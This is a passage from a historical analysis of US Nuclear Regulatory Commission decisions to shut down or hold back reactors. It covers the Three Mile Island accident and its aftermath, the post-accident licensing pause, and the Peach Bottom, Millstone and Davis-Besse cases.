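At the June meeting, Gilinsky asked whether the NRC was applying a consistent standard to all the plants. Darrell Eisenhut of the NRC's staff said he thought it was. He said Brunswick and Indian Point 3 differed from the original five in how their designers had used signed addition and done the rest of the earthquake analysis, and that the NRC had kept plants shut when their operators could not justify restarting them.

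That explains the decisions the NRC had reached by June better than it explains the difference in procedure. In March the NRC assumed the worst about four plants before anyone had recalculated their pipes. In April it asked for information first and let plants operate while they gathered it. If it had treated Indian Point 3 as it treated FitzPatrick, it would have shut the reactor until the reanalysis was complete. If it had instead asked Maine Yankee for information, with a shorter deadline, it might have learned before the plant lost ten weeks of operation that only 19 lines were affected.

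The checks continued for years. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 79-07*, a later review by the contractor Parameter, Inc., found that the NRC could close the matter at 111 of 124 facilities and proposed further follow-up at the other 13.

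## Shutdowns and the licensing pause after Three Mile Island

Two weeks after the NRC ordered five reactors shut over faulty earthquake calculations, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered the worst accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. In *Three Mile Island*, the NRC's historian J. Samuel Walker calls the accident the most important event in fifty years of US nuclear regulation. Other reactors of the same make shut down for several weeks that spring. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut until October 1985. The NRC also stopped issuing operating licences for new reactors until February 1980.

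### The accident and the reactors that resembled it

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 stopped. Steam generators carry heat away from a reactor, so pressure in the cooling system rose and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open for more than two hours and cooling water poured out, while a light in the control room made the valve appear shut. A gauge also made the system look too full, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the water. The core overheated and about half of it melted, although little radioactivity escaped and nobody has detected any effect on health.

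Babcock & Wilcox had designed the reactor, and much the same thing had already happened at another plant that used one of its reactors. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, the crew found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was unharmed. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned colleagues in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. The company had still not sent its customers new instructions when Unit 2's core melted.

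The design also made such emergencies more likely. Babcock & Wilcox's steam generators held little water, so they could boil dry within minutes of losing their supply. A loss of feedwater did not directly shut the reactor down, and the relief valve was set to open before the pressure rose high enough to trigger a shutdown. A fairly ordinary pump failure could therefore open the valve, and if the valve then failed to close, the operators had little time to notice.

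### The sister reactors stop by agreement

The company had supplied eight other operating reactors, including Three Mile Island's Unit 1. In April the NRC sent their owners bulletins with new instructions but let the reactors keep running. Time's *Nixing Nukes* described the debate over whether to go further. Some critics wanted every nuclear plant in the country shut, while others pointed to the plants' safety records and the coming summer peak in electricity demand.

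By late April the NRC's staff had concluded that the Babcock & Wilcox design was unusually sensitive to failures in the feedwater system. After meetings with the staff, the reactors' owners agreed in writing to make changes, and to shut down their reactors, or keep them shut down, until the changes were complete. Duke Power, which owned three of the reactors, agreed to a more gradual schedule. The NRC confirmed these commitments in May with immediately effective orders.

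The owners had to complete five tasks before restarting:

- make the auxiliary feedwater system, which takes over when the main pumps fail, faster and more reliable;
- write procedures for running that system without the plant's automatic control system;
- install a direct signal to shut the reactor down when it lost its main feedwater or its turbine stopped;
- analyse how small leaks would develop, and tell operators what to do about them;
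- put a senior operator who had practised the Three Mile Island accident on a simulator in the control room.

These conditions were narrow, and an owner could meet most of them with wiring, calculations and training. The NRC's director of reactor regulation decided whether the work was good enough, so no reactor had to wait for a hearing. The owners also promised longer-term improvements that they could make after restarting.

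| Reactor | Owner | NRC order, 1979 | NRC permission to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oconee 1, 2 and 3, South Carolina | Duke Power | 7 May | Mid-May |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 1 | Arkansas Power & Light | Mid-May | End of May |
| Rancho Seco, California | Sacramento Municipal Utility District | 7 May | 27 June |
| Crystal River 3, Florida | Florida Power | Mid-May | Early July |
| Davis-Besse 1, Ohio | Toledo Edison | Mid-May | Early July |

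The shutdowns were hardly voluntary. The owners knew that the NRC's staff favoured closing the plants, and in March the agency had closed five others within days. By agreeing, the owners avoided a contested order and gained some influence over the conditions. The NRC stopped the reactors without first having to defend its evidence.

The bargaining also left room for exceptions, and the order of 7 May let Oconee 1 and 2 keep operating although Duke had not finished the changes. Opponents petitioned the commissioners to reconsider, complaining that the commissioners had been misled about the risk of a power shortage. They attached an analysis showing that the region had more than enough spare capacity to run without Oconee. In March the NRC had said that it could not take economic effects into account. Considering a power shortage did not flatly contradict that position, because a shortage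 can endanger people as well as cost them money, but the supply argument deserved better scrutiny than the petitioners thought it had received.

Utilities lobbied against shutdowns. Thad Cochran, a member of Congress from Mississippi, forwarded the NRC a telegram from the president of Mississippi Power & Light, who was concerned about closing the Babcock & Wilcox plants. The NRC apologised for its late reply, explaining that it was busy with the accident and the investigations into it.

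That workload may help explain why the NRC took a month to stop reactors similar to the one that had just melted, when it had taken only five days to stop reactors whose pipes might fail in an earthquake. Another possible reason is that new instructions could reduce the chance of operators repeating Unit 2's mistakes, but could not have fixed the pipes. Even so, the NRC was relying on operators to compensate for a weak design, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX forty years later. No sister reactor had an accident that April, but an incident at Davis-Besse in 1977 had already shown that other trained crews could make the same error as the operators at Three Mile Island.

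The analysis continued after the reactors had restarted. On 18 July the NRC met the owners to discuss small leaks and whether the main coolant pumps should keep running during them, according to the NRC's *Summary of Meeting Held on July 18, 1979* (1979). In April the agency had told operators to keep some of the pumps on. Later in July it told them to switch the pumps off, because new calculations indicated that running them could make some leaks worse. By then the NRC had cleared every sister reactor except Unit 1, so those reactors had restarted with an emergency instruction that was wrong.

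### Six years for the undamaged reactor

Unit 1 was shut down for refuelling on the day of the accident. In July 1979 the NRC ordered its owner, Metropolitan Edison, to keep it shut down, and on 9 August the NRC gave its reasons and set up a hearing. Unit 1 needed the same changes as the other Babcock & Wilcox reactors, but it also shared some facilities with Unit 2, which was wrecked and contaminated. The NRC doubted the site's emergency plans and, more seriously, the company's competence to run a reactor.

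The order gave local residents and campaigners a say in the conditions for restart, which they did not have at the sister plants. A three-member Licensing Board would hear the evidence before the commissioners decided. According to *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, compiled by Three Mile Island Alert, a local group that opposed the restart, the commissioners at first promised to hear any appeal themselves, which would have saved time. They later sent appeals through the agency's Appeal Board instead.

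The Licensing Board ruled in August 1981 that the company had shown it could manage the plant. By then, the NRC had discovered that two operators had cheated in its April examinations for senior operators' licences. According to the NRC's *Summary of July 27, 1982 Partial Initial Decision on Restart of TMI-1*, the board reopened the hearing to consider what the cheating implied about the company's management. Gary Milhollin, the law professor who presided over this part of the hearing, was more critical of the company than the board was. In July 1982 the board again found in favour of a restart, with conditions.

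Three Mile Island Alert, the Union of Concerned Scientists, and a local couple, Marjorie and Norman Aamodt, appealed. They argued that the board had been wrong to accept the company's management as competent, according to the NRC's record of the appeal. In May 1984 the Appeal Board sent three management issues back for more hearings. One was operator training, because people had cheated on the examinations, which made them poor evidence that the training worked. Another was leak testing at Unit 1. The third was a message in which Herman Dieckamp, president of the parent company, told a congressman that nobody interpreted a pressure surge on the day of the accident as a sign of core damage. Metropolitan Edison's *Licensee's Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (1985) devotes more than 250 pages to training alone.

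Meanwhile, new evidence of dishonesty emerged at Unit 2. Harold Hartman, a former operator, had alleged that staff falsified tests of how fast water was leaking from the reactor's cooling system. A reactor that leaked too much had to shut down. Federal prosecutors brought charges, and on 29 February 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one count concerning the tests and did not contest the rest. It paid $45,000 in penalties and put $1 million into a fund for emergency planning near the plant, according to *Guilty plea in Three Mile Island Disaster*.

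The commissioners then had to decide how much past misconduct should count against a reorganised company. GPU Nuclear, a new subsidiary of the same parent, General Public Utilities, now ran the site. In June 1984 the commissioners asked the parties whether the management concerns that had justified immediate shutdown in 1979 still justified it, according to the NRC staff's reply. They also asked whether Hartman's allegations required the NRC to reopen the restart hearing.

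On 29 May 1985 the NRC's commissioners voted four to one to let Unit 1 restart. They concluded that they did not need to wait for the agency's boards to settle two remaining management questions. James Asselstine, who voted against, argued that the agency had accepted "Band-Aid, short-term fixes" without dealing with the company's character, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. Chairman Nunzio Palladino replied that the management faults of 1979 had been corrected and that a different, better organisation now ran the plant. The Christian Science Monitor's *Decision to restart reactor at Three Mile Island is symbolic win* (1985) reports that Pennsylvania's governor and both its senators had asked the NRC to wait for further hearings. Opponents went to court, which delayed the restart until 3 October.

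Asselstine had identified a real problem with the conditions for restarting the reactor. Engineers can test whether a new shutdown signal works, but they have no comparable test of a company's honesty. The NRC could look at who had left, how the company now trained its operators and whether they passed properly supervised exams. But any new disclosure about the past could reopen the argument over the company's honesty, and a hearing into management was likely to produce such disclosures. Without the hearings, though, the NRC might have allowed the reactor to restart knowing much less about how its operators had qualified.

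Damaged equipment, as well as the hearings, kept Unit 1 shut during the six years. In November 1981 the company found that corrosion had damaged many of the tubes in the reactor's steam generators while the plant stood idle, and repairing them and getting the repairs approved took years. The reactor could not have run during much of that time even if the company had won every hearing.

Unit 1 ran until 2019, when its owner closed it for economic reasons. That record is some evidence that the reactor and its new managers were fit to operate in 1985. It provides little evidence about 1981, before the company had dealt with the cheating, and none about whether the old management could have been trusted in 1979.

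### Whether residents' fear could keep a reactor shut

People Against Nuclear Energy, an association of Harrisburg-area residents, also objected that restarting Unit 1 would severely damage the mental health of people living nearby and harm the stability of their communities. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the NRC refused to take evidence on this. The association sued under the Atomic Energy Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions.

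In 1982 a federal appeals court held in *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the environmental law required the NRC to consider psychological health. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling on 19 April 1983 in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy*.

The Court accepted that the Act could cover effects on human health, including mental health, but only if they were closely enough caused by a change in the physical environment. The residents argued that restarting the reactor would cause distress indirectly, by creating a risk of an accident that people would be aware of. The Court held that a risk is not itself a physical change, so the link between the restart and the distress failed the test of a "reasonably close causal relationship", as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy*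 (1983) summarised it.

The Court decided only what the NRC had to study, not whether the residents' distress was real or whether Unit 1 was safe. *Psychological harm after PANE*, a law article on the decision, argues that the Court's reasoning still generally requires agencies to consider psychological effects when the causal link is close enough.

If the residents had won, the NRC would have had to study their fear and take it into account, but the Act would not have forbidden a restart. No repair to the reactor could have removed that fear, and a long public inquiry into the company's failings could easily have made it worse.

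### What the Kemeny Commission could not agree on

President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island two weeks after the accident. The twelve-member body is usually called the Kemeny Commission, after its chairman, John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. In its October 1979 report, the commission criticized the regulator as harshly as the operators. It found that the NRC lacked the "organizational and management capabilities necessary for the effective pursuit of safety goals" and recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator.

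The Kemeny Commission recommended that the NRC review each application for a construction permit or operating licence separately. It did not recommend closing operating reactors or stopping all new ones. Before granting a permit or licence, the Commission wanted the NRC to consider whether the plant needed the safety improvements proposed since the accident and whether the company was competent to run it. State and local emergency plans would also need approval first.

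Several commission members proposed a stronger measure, under which the NRC would issue no new construction permits until the investigations had finished and the President and Congress had had time to consider the results, including the proposal to restructure the agency. Kemeny recorded in the commission's *Supplemental Views* that six members voted in favour, four voted against and two abstained. The proposal needed seven votes, so the abstentions defeated it. Kemeny, who had voted for it, wrote that he very much regretted the outcome. He and three others had also supported a stronger version. A television reporter learned of the split before the report came out.

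There was a good argument for the moratorium. The commission had just concluded that the NRC could not do its job properly, so it made little sense to let it approve plants that would run for decades. But the proposal would not have reduced any immediate danger, because a plant without a construction permit has no nuclear fuel. It also had no clear end, because even after the investigations finished, nobody could say when Congress had had an "adequate opportunity" to consider them.

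### The pause in operating licences

The NRC had meanwhile imposed its own pause on both operating licences and construction permits. It began informally after the accident, when many of the staff who reviewed applications were working on Three Mile Island. In October 1979 the commissioners announced that they would issue no new permits or licences without considering each one themselves. In November they suspended the rule that had let a licensing board's approval take effect before they reviewed it.

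The pause withheld licenses from plants that had never operated, which was legally much easier than shutting down running reactors. No running reactor stopped because of it. The pause was expensive only for the few owners whose reactors were finished or nearly finished.

Carter rejected the idea of a single administrator but supported the pause. On 7 December he urged the NRC to end it as soon as possible, and within six months. On 29 February 1980 the agency issued its first licence since the accident, allowing the Tennessee Valley Authority's Sequoyah 1 to run at up to 5 percent of full power for testing. At that level a reactor produces much less heat and accumulates far less radioactive material, so the NRC could let the crew practise on a real plant while it finalised the new requirements.

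The first full-power licence after the accident went to North Anna 2 in Virginia in August 1980, almost 17 months later, and Sequoyah 1 received one the next month. The NRC's list of reactors still licensed in 2024 includes none that first received a full-power licence in 1979 and only these two from 1980.

The NRC gathered its new requirements into an Action Plan, published in May 1980, and set them out in more detail that November. The requirements applied to both operating and new plants, on different timetables. Control rooms had to show directly whether a relief valve was open and have instruments to warn operators if the core was losing its cooling. Every shift needed an adviser with engineering training. Owners had to review the layout of their control rooms and set up separate centres for managing an emergency. To get a full-power licence, a plant also needed workable plans for evacuating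 and sheltering people in the surrounding area.

These requirements are the best argument for the pause. Reactors licensed during 1979 would have needed many of the same changes soon afterwards, when radiation made some of the work harder and each shutdown meant buying replacement power. The pause also gave the NRC time to learn from an accident it did not yet understand. But the NRC let about 70 existing reactors run while it worked out what new ones would need. This difference in treatment is hard to justify by risk alone, because an old reactor with a confusing control room was no safer than a new one. The cost of stopping all the existing reactors explains it better.

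### Did the pause end nuclear construction?

Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors several years before the accident at Three Mile Island. They ordered about 40 in 1973, but only four in 1975 and two in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and construction was running late and over budget. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* reports that no reactor construction started after 1977, two years before the accident, until 2013. It attributes the gap largely to cheaper gas-fired power and earlier construction delays. The association represents the nuclear industry, so it had no obvious reason to play down the harm done by regulators.

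The dates of later cancellations also count against the claim. The NRC's list of cancelled reactors includes Marble Hill in Indiana, abandoned in 1985, and Midland in Michigan, abandoned in 1986. Both projects already had construction permits, and the pause had ended years before they were abandoned. At North Anna, the site of the first full-power licence after the accident, the owner cancelled Unit 4 in 1980 and Unit 3 in 1982.

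The accident itself is harder to rule out as a cause of the industry's decline. Plants under construction had to adopt the new requirements, sometimes by tearing out finished work, and each delay became more expensive as interest rates rose. Public opposition also grew. Jeffrey Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner, blamed both interest rates and the accident for the decline, according to ENR's *Feds Approve New Nuclear Powerplant Units in Georgia*. Nobody can cleanly separate their effects, because the same projects suffered from both.

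But the pause was only a small part of this. It delayed a few completed reactors by about a year, and the NRC licensed more than 40 others to run at full power in the decade after the pause ended.

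## Reactors stopped for bad management, and one that was not stopped in time

The NRC kept the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island shut partly because it doubted the company that ran it. In 1987 similar doubts led the agency to shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, although no equipment had failed. Operators there had been sleeping in the control room, and their managers had let them.

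Two later cases also arose from an owner's actions or neglect. From 1996 the NRC kept three reactors at Millstone in Connecticut from restarting, after an engineer's complaint led to the discovery that the plant did not match its own safety documents. In November 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, whose owner had not properly checked for the kind of cracks found at other plants. The NRC never issued the order, and when the owner later inspected the reactor, it found a deep cavity in the lid.

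In the nuclear industry, *safety culture* means the shared habits and attitudes that determine whether a company's staff put safety first. A bad safety culture is a latent hazard, but engineers cannot calculate it the way they calculate the stress in a pipe.

### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom. On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office received a tip that operators had been sleeping on duty. Investigators confirmed enough of it that on 31 March Victor Stello, the agency's executive director, ordered the company to shut Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already down for refuelling, and he ordered the company to keep it shut.

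The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reported that control-room staff, including shift supervisors, had at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties for at least five months, especially between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Their managers either knew and tolerated it or should have known. NRC witnesses later testified that on at least two occasions three of the four people responsible for running the plant had been asleep at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, Stello (1988) told the commissioners that staff had also played video games and sometimes left the control-room area unattended.

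Some of the evidence was much weaker. In May a company lawyer told the NRC that an operator had supposedly had to wake an NRC inspector twice. The story had passed from the operator to a technical adviser, then to a company investigator, and then to the lawyer (Gutierrez, 1987, *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*).

Stello reasoned that the company's record and the new findings showed that it knew, or should have known, that its operators were unwilling or unable to follow the rules, and that it had failed to correct them. He concluded that the NRC therefore lacked "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, and that continued operation was an immediate threat to the public. He did not claim that an accident was about to happen. Lochbaum (2018), in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists,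 quotes his reasoning from the order.

That reasoning depended on the managers' failure. If only the operators had been at fault, Philadelphia Electric could have suspended them and brought in others. But the managers had tolerated the sleeping, so the NRC could hardly trust them to supervise the replacements. The company was also short of replacements because it had been slow to train new operators.

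The NRC had plenty of earlier warnings. It had fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984 over staff errors. In June 1985 one of its inspectors saw an operator at the reactor controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he had only been trying to make the inspector think he was asleep. The NRC imposed another fine, of $200,000, in June 1986.

The industry's own watchdog, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had also tried to get Peach Bottom to improve. Utilities set up INPO after Three Mile Island to evaluate one another's plants. It found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and put the plant in its lowest category a year later. Its president, Zack Pate, told Philadelphia Electric's chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". In a January 1988 letter in the NRC's files, Pate wrote that executives had repeatedly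 responded to these warnings defensively. INPO had no power to shut a reactor, and more than two years of its warnings had not stopped the sleeping, whereas the NRC shut the plant down a week after the tip.

The NRC's 1987 order to shut down Peach Bottom was unusual because it was based on how people behaved. Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* calls it the only time the NRC has ordered a nuclear plant to shut down, but the NRC also ordered five reactors to shut down in 1979.

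### Two years to change a company

Under the order, the NRC would not consider a restart until Philadelphia Electric submitted a detailed plan for running the plant safely. The company submitted one in August 1987. In it, the company blamed poor leadership at the plant, too few trained operators, an outdated culture and slowness at headquarters, but most of the remedies were for the plant rather than headquarters.

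NRC chairman Lando Zech met the company's executives in September. A spokesman called his rebuke the strongest "tongue-lashing" he had heard Zech give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). In October the NRC's staff stopped reviewing the plan. They objected that the company had not dealt with its failure to find and correct its own problems, or shown how its proposed changes would remove the causes it had listed.

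Pate's letter shows how hard it was to get the executives to accept their share of the blame. On 10 September the company's chief operating officer told him that an outside consultant had found that the problems were confined to the plant. The next day the consultant's president told Pate that the problems were rooted in the corporate organisation, and that he had clearly told the company so weeks earlier. Pate took the episode as another sign that the executives could not face the problem, though he did not accuse either man of lying.

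In March 1988 the chief executive and the chief operating officer retired, and the company submitted a revised plan in April. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) describes how the staff turned such a vague problem into one they could check. The company listed nine failings from the shutdown order, traced them to four causes, and set specific tasks and dates for removing each cause. Once the NRC accepted the plan, completing it became the main condition for restart. Inspectors then had to judge whether the changes were working.

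The company separated its nuclear business from its other power stations and replaced the managers in charge of operations. It began promoting people on performance instead of seniority and put a manager with an engineering degree on every shift. It also replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones.

Most of the operators stayed. The NRC decided not to revoke their licences because they had completed a long retraining programme, had mostly admitted their responsibility, and had worked for managers who allowed the sleeping. It also thought keeping experienced operators was safer than losing them. In August 1988 the NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million, its largest penalty up to then, and 33 current or former operators between $500 and $1,000 each. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*, the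 NRC had never before fined individual operators.

The commissioners voted 3–0 in spring 1989 to lift the order. Unit 2 restarted on 22 May, almost 26 months after the shutdown, and Unit 3 in December. The Los Angeles Times put the cost at about $250 million for modifications, replacement power and the company's share of the fine. According to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987), Philadelphia Electric told the regulator it would not ask customers to pay for replacement power where the NRC's order was the sole cause of the outage. Shareholders therefore bore much of the cost of the managers' failure.

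The plant stayed shut for two years, a long time when nothing was physically wrong with it, but it is hard to blame the NRC alone. The company spent the first year defending its executives. Even at the end, the inspectors could not be certain that attitudes had changed. When Commissioner James Curtiss visited in March 1989, they told him this would take more time. He was also troubled to learn that four of the six new shift managers would probably move to other jobs within 10 months. To limit the risk, the NRC planned to have inspectors at the plant around the clock during start-up and to require its permission before each further stage.

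The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the restart in 1989. It found the NRC's decisions reasonable but said the agency needed consistent criteria for judging whether a plant was ready. In 1990 the NRC issued guidelines for approving restarts and later used them at Millstone.

### A second tip at Peach Bottom

In March 2007 the NRC received another tip about workers sleeping at Peach Bottom, this time security guards employed by a contractor. It waited a month and then wrote to Exelon, which by then owned the plant, to ask whether the guards were attentive. Exelon replied that they were. NRC inspectors checked in August and agreed.

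In September a New York television station broadcast videos of guards asleep on three dates between June and August. A guard had made the videos and reported the problem to his managers, who told him to stop filming. He was suspended a week after the broadcast. The NRC issued a formal finding against Exelon but did not fine it or stop either reactor.

Lochbaum argues that the NRC treated the same misconduct, sleeping on duty, in opposite ways, so one response must have been too harsh or the other too mild. The comparison is not quite fair, because sleeping operators may miss the start of an accident, whereas sleeping guards in a standby room matter only if someone attacks the plant. The NRC's handling of the two tips is more revealing. In 1987 it investigated the claim itself and had enough evidence within a week. In 2007 it first asked the company, which had a strong incentive to say that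 nothing was wrong. Its inspectors then had little chance of catching anyone, because guards stay awake when they know an inspector is present.

### George Galatis and the Millstone records

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone. When operators refuel a reactor, they move used fuel into a deep pool of water, where it continues to give off heat. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, believed that it was breaking the safety rules for the pool at Unit 1. The company regularly moved all of the reactor's fuel into the pool at once, although its safety analysis was based on normally moving only about a third.

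On 21 August 1995 Galatis and the campaign group We the People petitioned the NRC to shut Unit 1 and penalise the company. Investigations by the NRC and its inspector general confirmed his complaint. By then the company had stopped the reactor for refuelling, which it expected to take 50 days. In December the NRC told the company to explain, before restarting the reactor, how it would comply with its licence.

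The wider problem was the plant's *safety analysis report*, the document in which an owner describes the plant and explains why it is safe. On 22 February 1996 the company completed an internal review of errors in Unit 1's report. The company blamed mistakes dating from the 1980s and a pattern of managers failing to correct known weaknesses, and acknowledged that its other reactors might have the same problems.

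Time magazine put Galatis on its cover on 4 March, with a story about his struggle with the company and the NRC's failure to enforce its own rules. Three days later the NRC demanded explanations about Units 2 and 3. The publicity may have made the agency move faster, but it did not start the process. The NRC had already put Millstone on its watch list of troubled plants in January, and it based the March letters on the company's review and its own inspections.

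In its search for mismatches, the company had recorded 881 errors in Unit 3's design and records by mid-June 1996, and 1,187 by 2 July. The company proposed to correct 597 of them before restarting the unit.

Many of the mismatches were only errors on paper, such as an out-of-date testing schedule. Others could have mattered in an accident. At Unit 2, the safety report said certain valves would close automatically, but they received no signal to do so. The accident calculations also assumed a more favourable flow of cooling water than the system delivered. At Unit 3, workers had left plastic shipping plugs in some measuring instruments. Engineers can show that a plant would survive an accident only if they know what the plant is like, so each mismatch weakened the case for letting it run.

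### Barred from restarting, but not ordered to shut

Millstone's owner shut down all three reactors, according to the history of events in the NRC's order of 14 August 1996, though the shutdowns are often described as the NRC's doing.

| Reactor | How it stopped | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Millstone 1 | Owner shut it on 4 November 1995 for planned refuelling | Owner closed it permanently |
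| Millstone 2 | Owner shut it on 20 February 1996 because debris could clog valves in the emergency cooling system | Restarted in spring 1999 |
| Millstone 3 | Owner shut it on 30 March 1996 because valves on an emergency feedwater pump did not meet NRC requirements | Restarted in summer 1998 |

The NRC then made it progressively harder to start them again. In June 1996 it moved all three to the most serious category on its watch list. Plants in that category had to stay shut until their owners showed substantial improvement, and they needed the commissioners' authorisation to restart (Taylor 1997, *Millstone Restart Review Process*). On 13 August the company promised in writing not to start any of the reactors without the commissioners' approval. The next day the NRC issued an order, effective immediately, requiring an independent check of the company's corrections.

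The reactors were therefore barred from restarting, although no order had shut them. This meant that Millstone's owner had to show why they should run again, much as an applicant for a new licence would, whereas at Peach Bottom the NRC's Stello had to justify stopping a running reactor.

This advantage depended on the owner stopping first. On 7 March 1996, while Unit 3 was running at full power, the NRC gave the company 30 days to explain how the failings at Unit 1 affected Unit 3. The NRC had some reason to wait, because its past inspections had found fewer design faults at Unit 3. But when the company shut the reactor three weeks later, two faults came to light that had existed since it began operating more than 10 years before.

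The independent check was an unusual return condition. The company had to hire an outside engineering firm to test whether its own review had found the problems and fixed them. Members of the public objected that a firm chosen and paid by the company, and dependent on the nuclear industry for much of its work, might be biased. The NRC responded with several safeguards:

- The NRC had to approve the firm. Its reviewers could not have worked on the reactor before or have a current financial interest in the company.
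- NRC staff would monitor technical discussions between the firm and the company.
- The firm had to send its findings to the company and the NRC at the same time.
- The NRC would decide which systems the firm examined, and a state advisory council could recommend one or two, so the company could not prepare only those it expected the firm to choose.

Nobody could recheck the whole plant, so for Unit 3 the staff planned an in-depth review of four of about 80 systems, with a narrower check of the others and of a sample of design changes. The staff reasoned that if outsiders found few new errors in four systems that the company had already reviewed, the company's review of the rest was probably sound too.

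The NRC also made the treatment of employees a condition of restart. A separate review had concluded that the working environment and management failures were primary reasons for the continuing problems with employees' safety concerns (NRC, 1996). The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's Implementation* (1996) required the company to plan how to handle such concerns without retaliation, and to pay for an outside body to oversee the plan. The NRC had good reason to protect employees who raised concerns, because an engineer's complaint had exposed the plant's problems.

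According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC's staff recommended restarting Unit 3 in June 1998, subject to some remaining work. The four commissioners approved the restart that month and approved Unit 2's the following April. Unit 1 never ran again, and neither did Haddam Neck, another of the company's reactors in Connecticut, which had similar problems. Lochbaum (2018), in *Containment Design Flaw at DC Cook Nuclear Plant*, says the owner closed both because it did not want to pay for the repairs.

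The complaint also led the NRC, in October 1996, to require other reactor owners to explain under oath how they kept their plants within their design limits, and to send teams of outside engineers to inspect some of the plants. At the DC Cook plant in Michigan, the engineers found that after a small pipe break, too little water might reach the pumps that kept the core cool, a flaw that had gone unnoticed for two decades. The owner shut both reactors in September 1997 and drilled holes in the inner walls so that the water could drain to the pumps.

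Lochbaum, usually a critic of the NRC, thinks the agency got this sequence about right. It confirmed the complaint at one reactor, looked for the same problem at the owner's other plants, and only then widened the search to the industry. He would have considered it excessive to shut every reactor over one complaint. His verdict is persuasive for the period after August 1995, but it does not excuse the preceding years, and the NRC itself acknowledged signs of weakness in its earlier oversight of Millstone.

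### The order that the NRC did not issue

At Davis-Besse in 2001, the NRC was concerned about the lid of the reactor vessel, a thick steel dome called the *head*. The control rods move in and out through metal tubes, or nozzles, that pass through the head. If a crack spread around a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could blow the nozzle out, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

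Inspectors found cracks of this kind at the Oconee plant in South Carolina early in 2001. In August the NRC asked the owners of the reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the reactor's next refuelling, due to start on 30 March 2002. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut it by 31 December.

FirstEnergy then offered to refuel on 16 February and to take extra precautions in the meantime, and the NRC dropped the order. The new date was 47 days later than the NRC had wanted and 42 days earlier than the company had planned. It looks like a compromise between the two schedules, since nothing about the cracks made mid-February a natural deadline.

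The inspection found that reactor water, which contains boric acid, had leaked from a cracked nozzle and eaten away the steel around it. Electricity Forum's *Problems at DavisBesse worse than expected* describes a hole the size of a pineapple through steel six and a half inches thick. Only a stainless steel liner three-eighths of an inch thick was left to hold back a pressure of more than a ton per square inch.

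The NRC had not known about the hole, but it had strong reasons to suspect cracks. Davis-Besse was one of seven operating reactors designed by Babcock & Wilcox, and by the end of 2001 owners had found cracked nozzles at the other six. But FirstEnergy had given the NRC a written account of its earlier inspections, which suggested that the head was in good enough condition to wait. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about those inspections.

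The documents at Davis-Besse were more dangerous than those at Millstone because they were the reason nobody checked them against the plant in time. Engineers at Millstone could make that comparison and list the differences.

### The owner's costs and the inspector general

The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, reported on the decision in December 2002. He found that the staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. He also concluded that the NRC had informally come to expect absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting a plant.

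The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, sharply criticised the report and defended his staff's judgement that the reactor could safely run until February.

Under the rule on adequate protection, the staff could weigh FirstEnergy's costs only if they were right that the reactor was safe enough to keep running. But the costs can affect that judgement, because an official who knows that a shutdown will be expensive may unknowingly ask for stronger evidence of danger.

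The inspector general's criticism of the demand for proof is harder to answer, because the NRC needs much less than proof to issue an immediately effective order. At Peach Bottom, Stello had treated the lack of assurance as sufficient grounds. The cracks in all six of six reactors made a stronger case for stopping Davis-Besse than the NRC seems to have recognised.

### The GAO's review of the risk calculation

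GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), published that May, found that the NRC had no guidance specifically for deciding whether to shut down a reactor. The staff had instead used guidance for judging whether an owner could change the terms of its licence, but they had not always followed it and had generally not recorded how they applied it.

Under that guidance, the NRC staff consider, among other things, how much a change would increase the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core. The NRC would not normally accept an increase of more than 1 in 100,000. According to the GAO, the staff's estimate for Davis-Besse was flawed and understated the risk, but it was still higher than the NRC generally accepted. The staff calculated the risk from cracked nozzles and left out the corrosion that was destroying the head.

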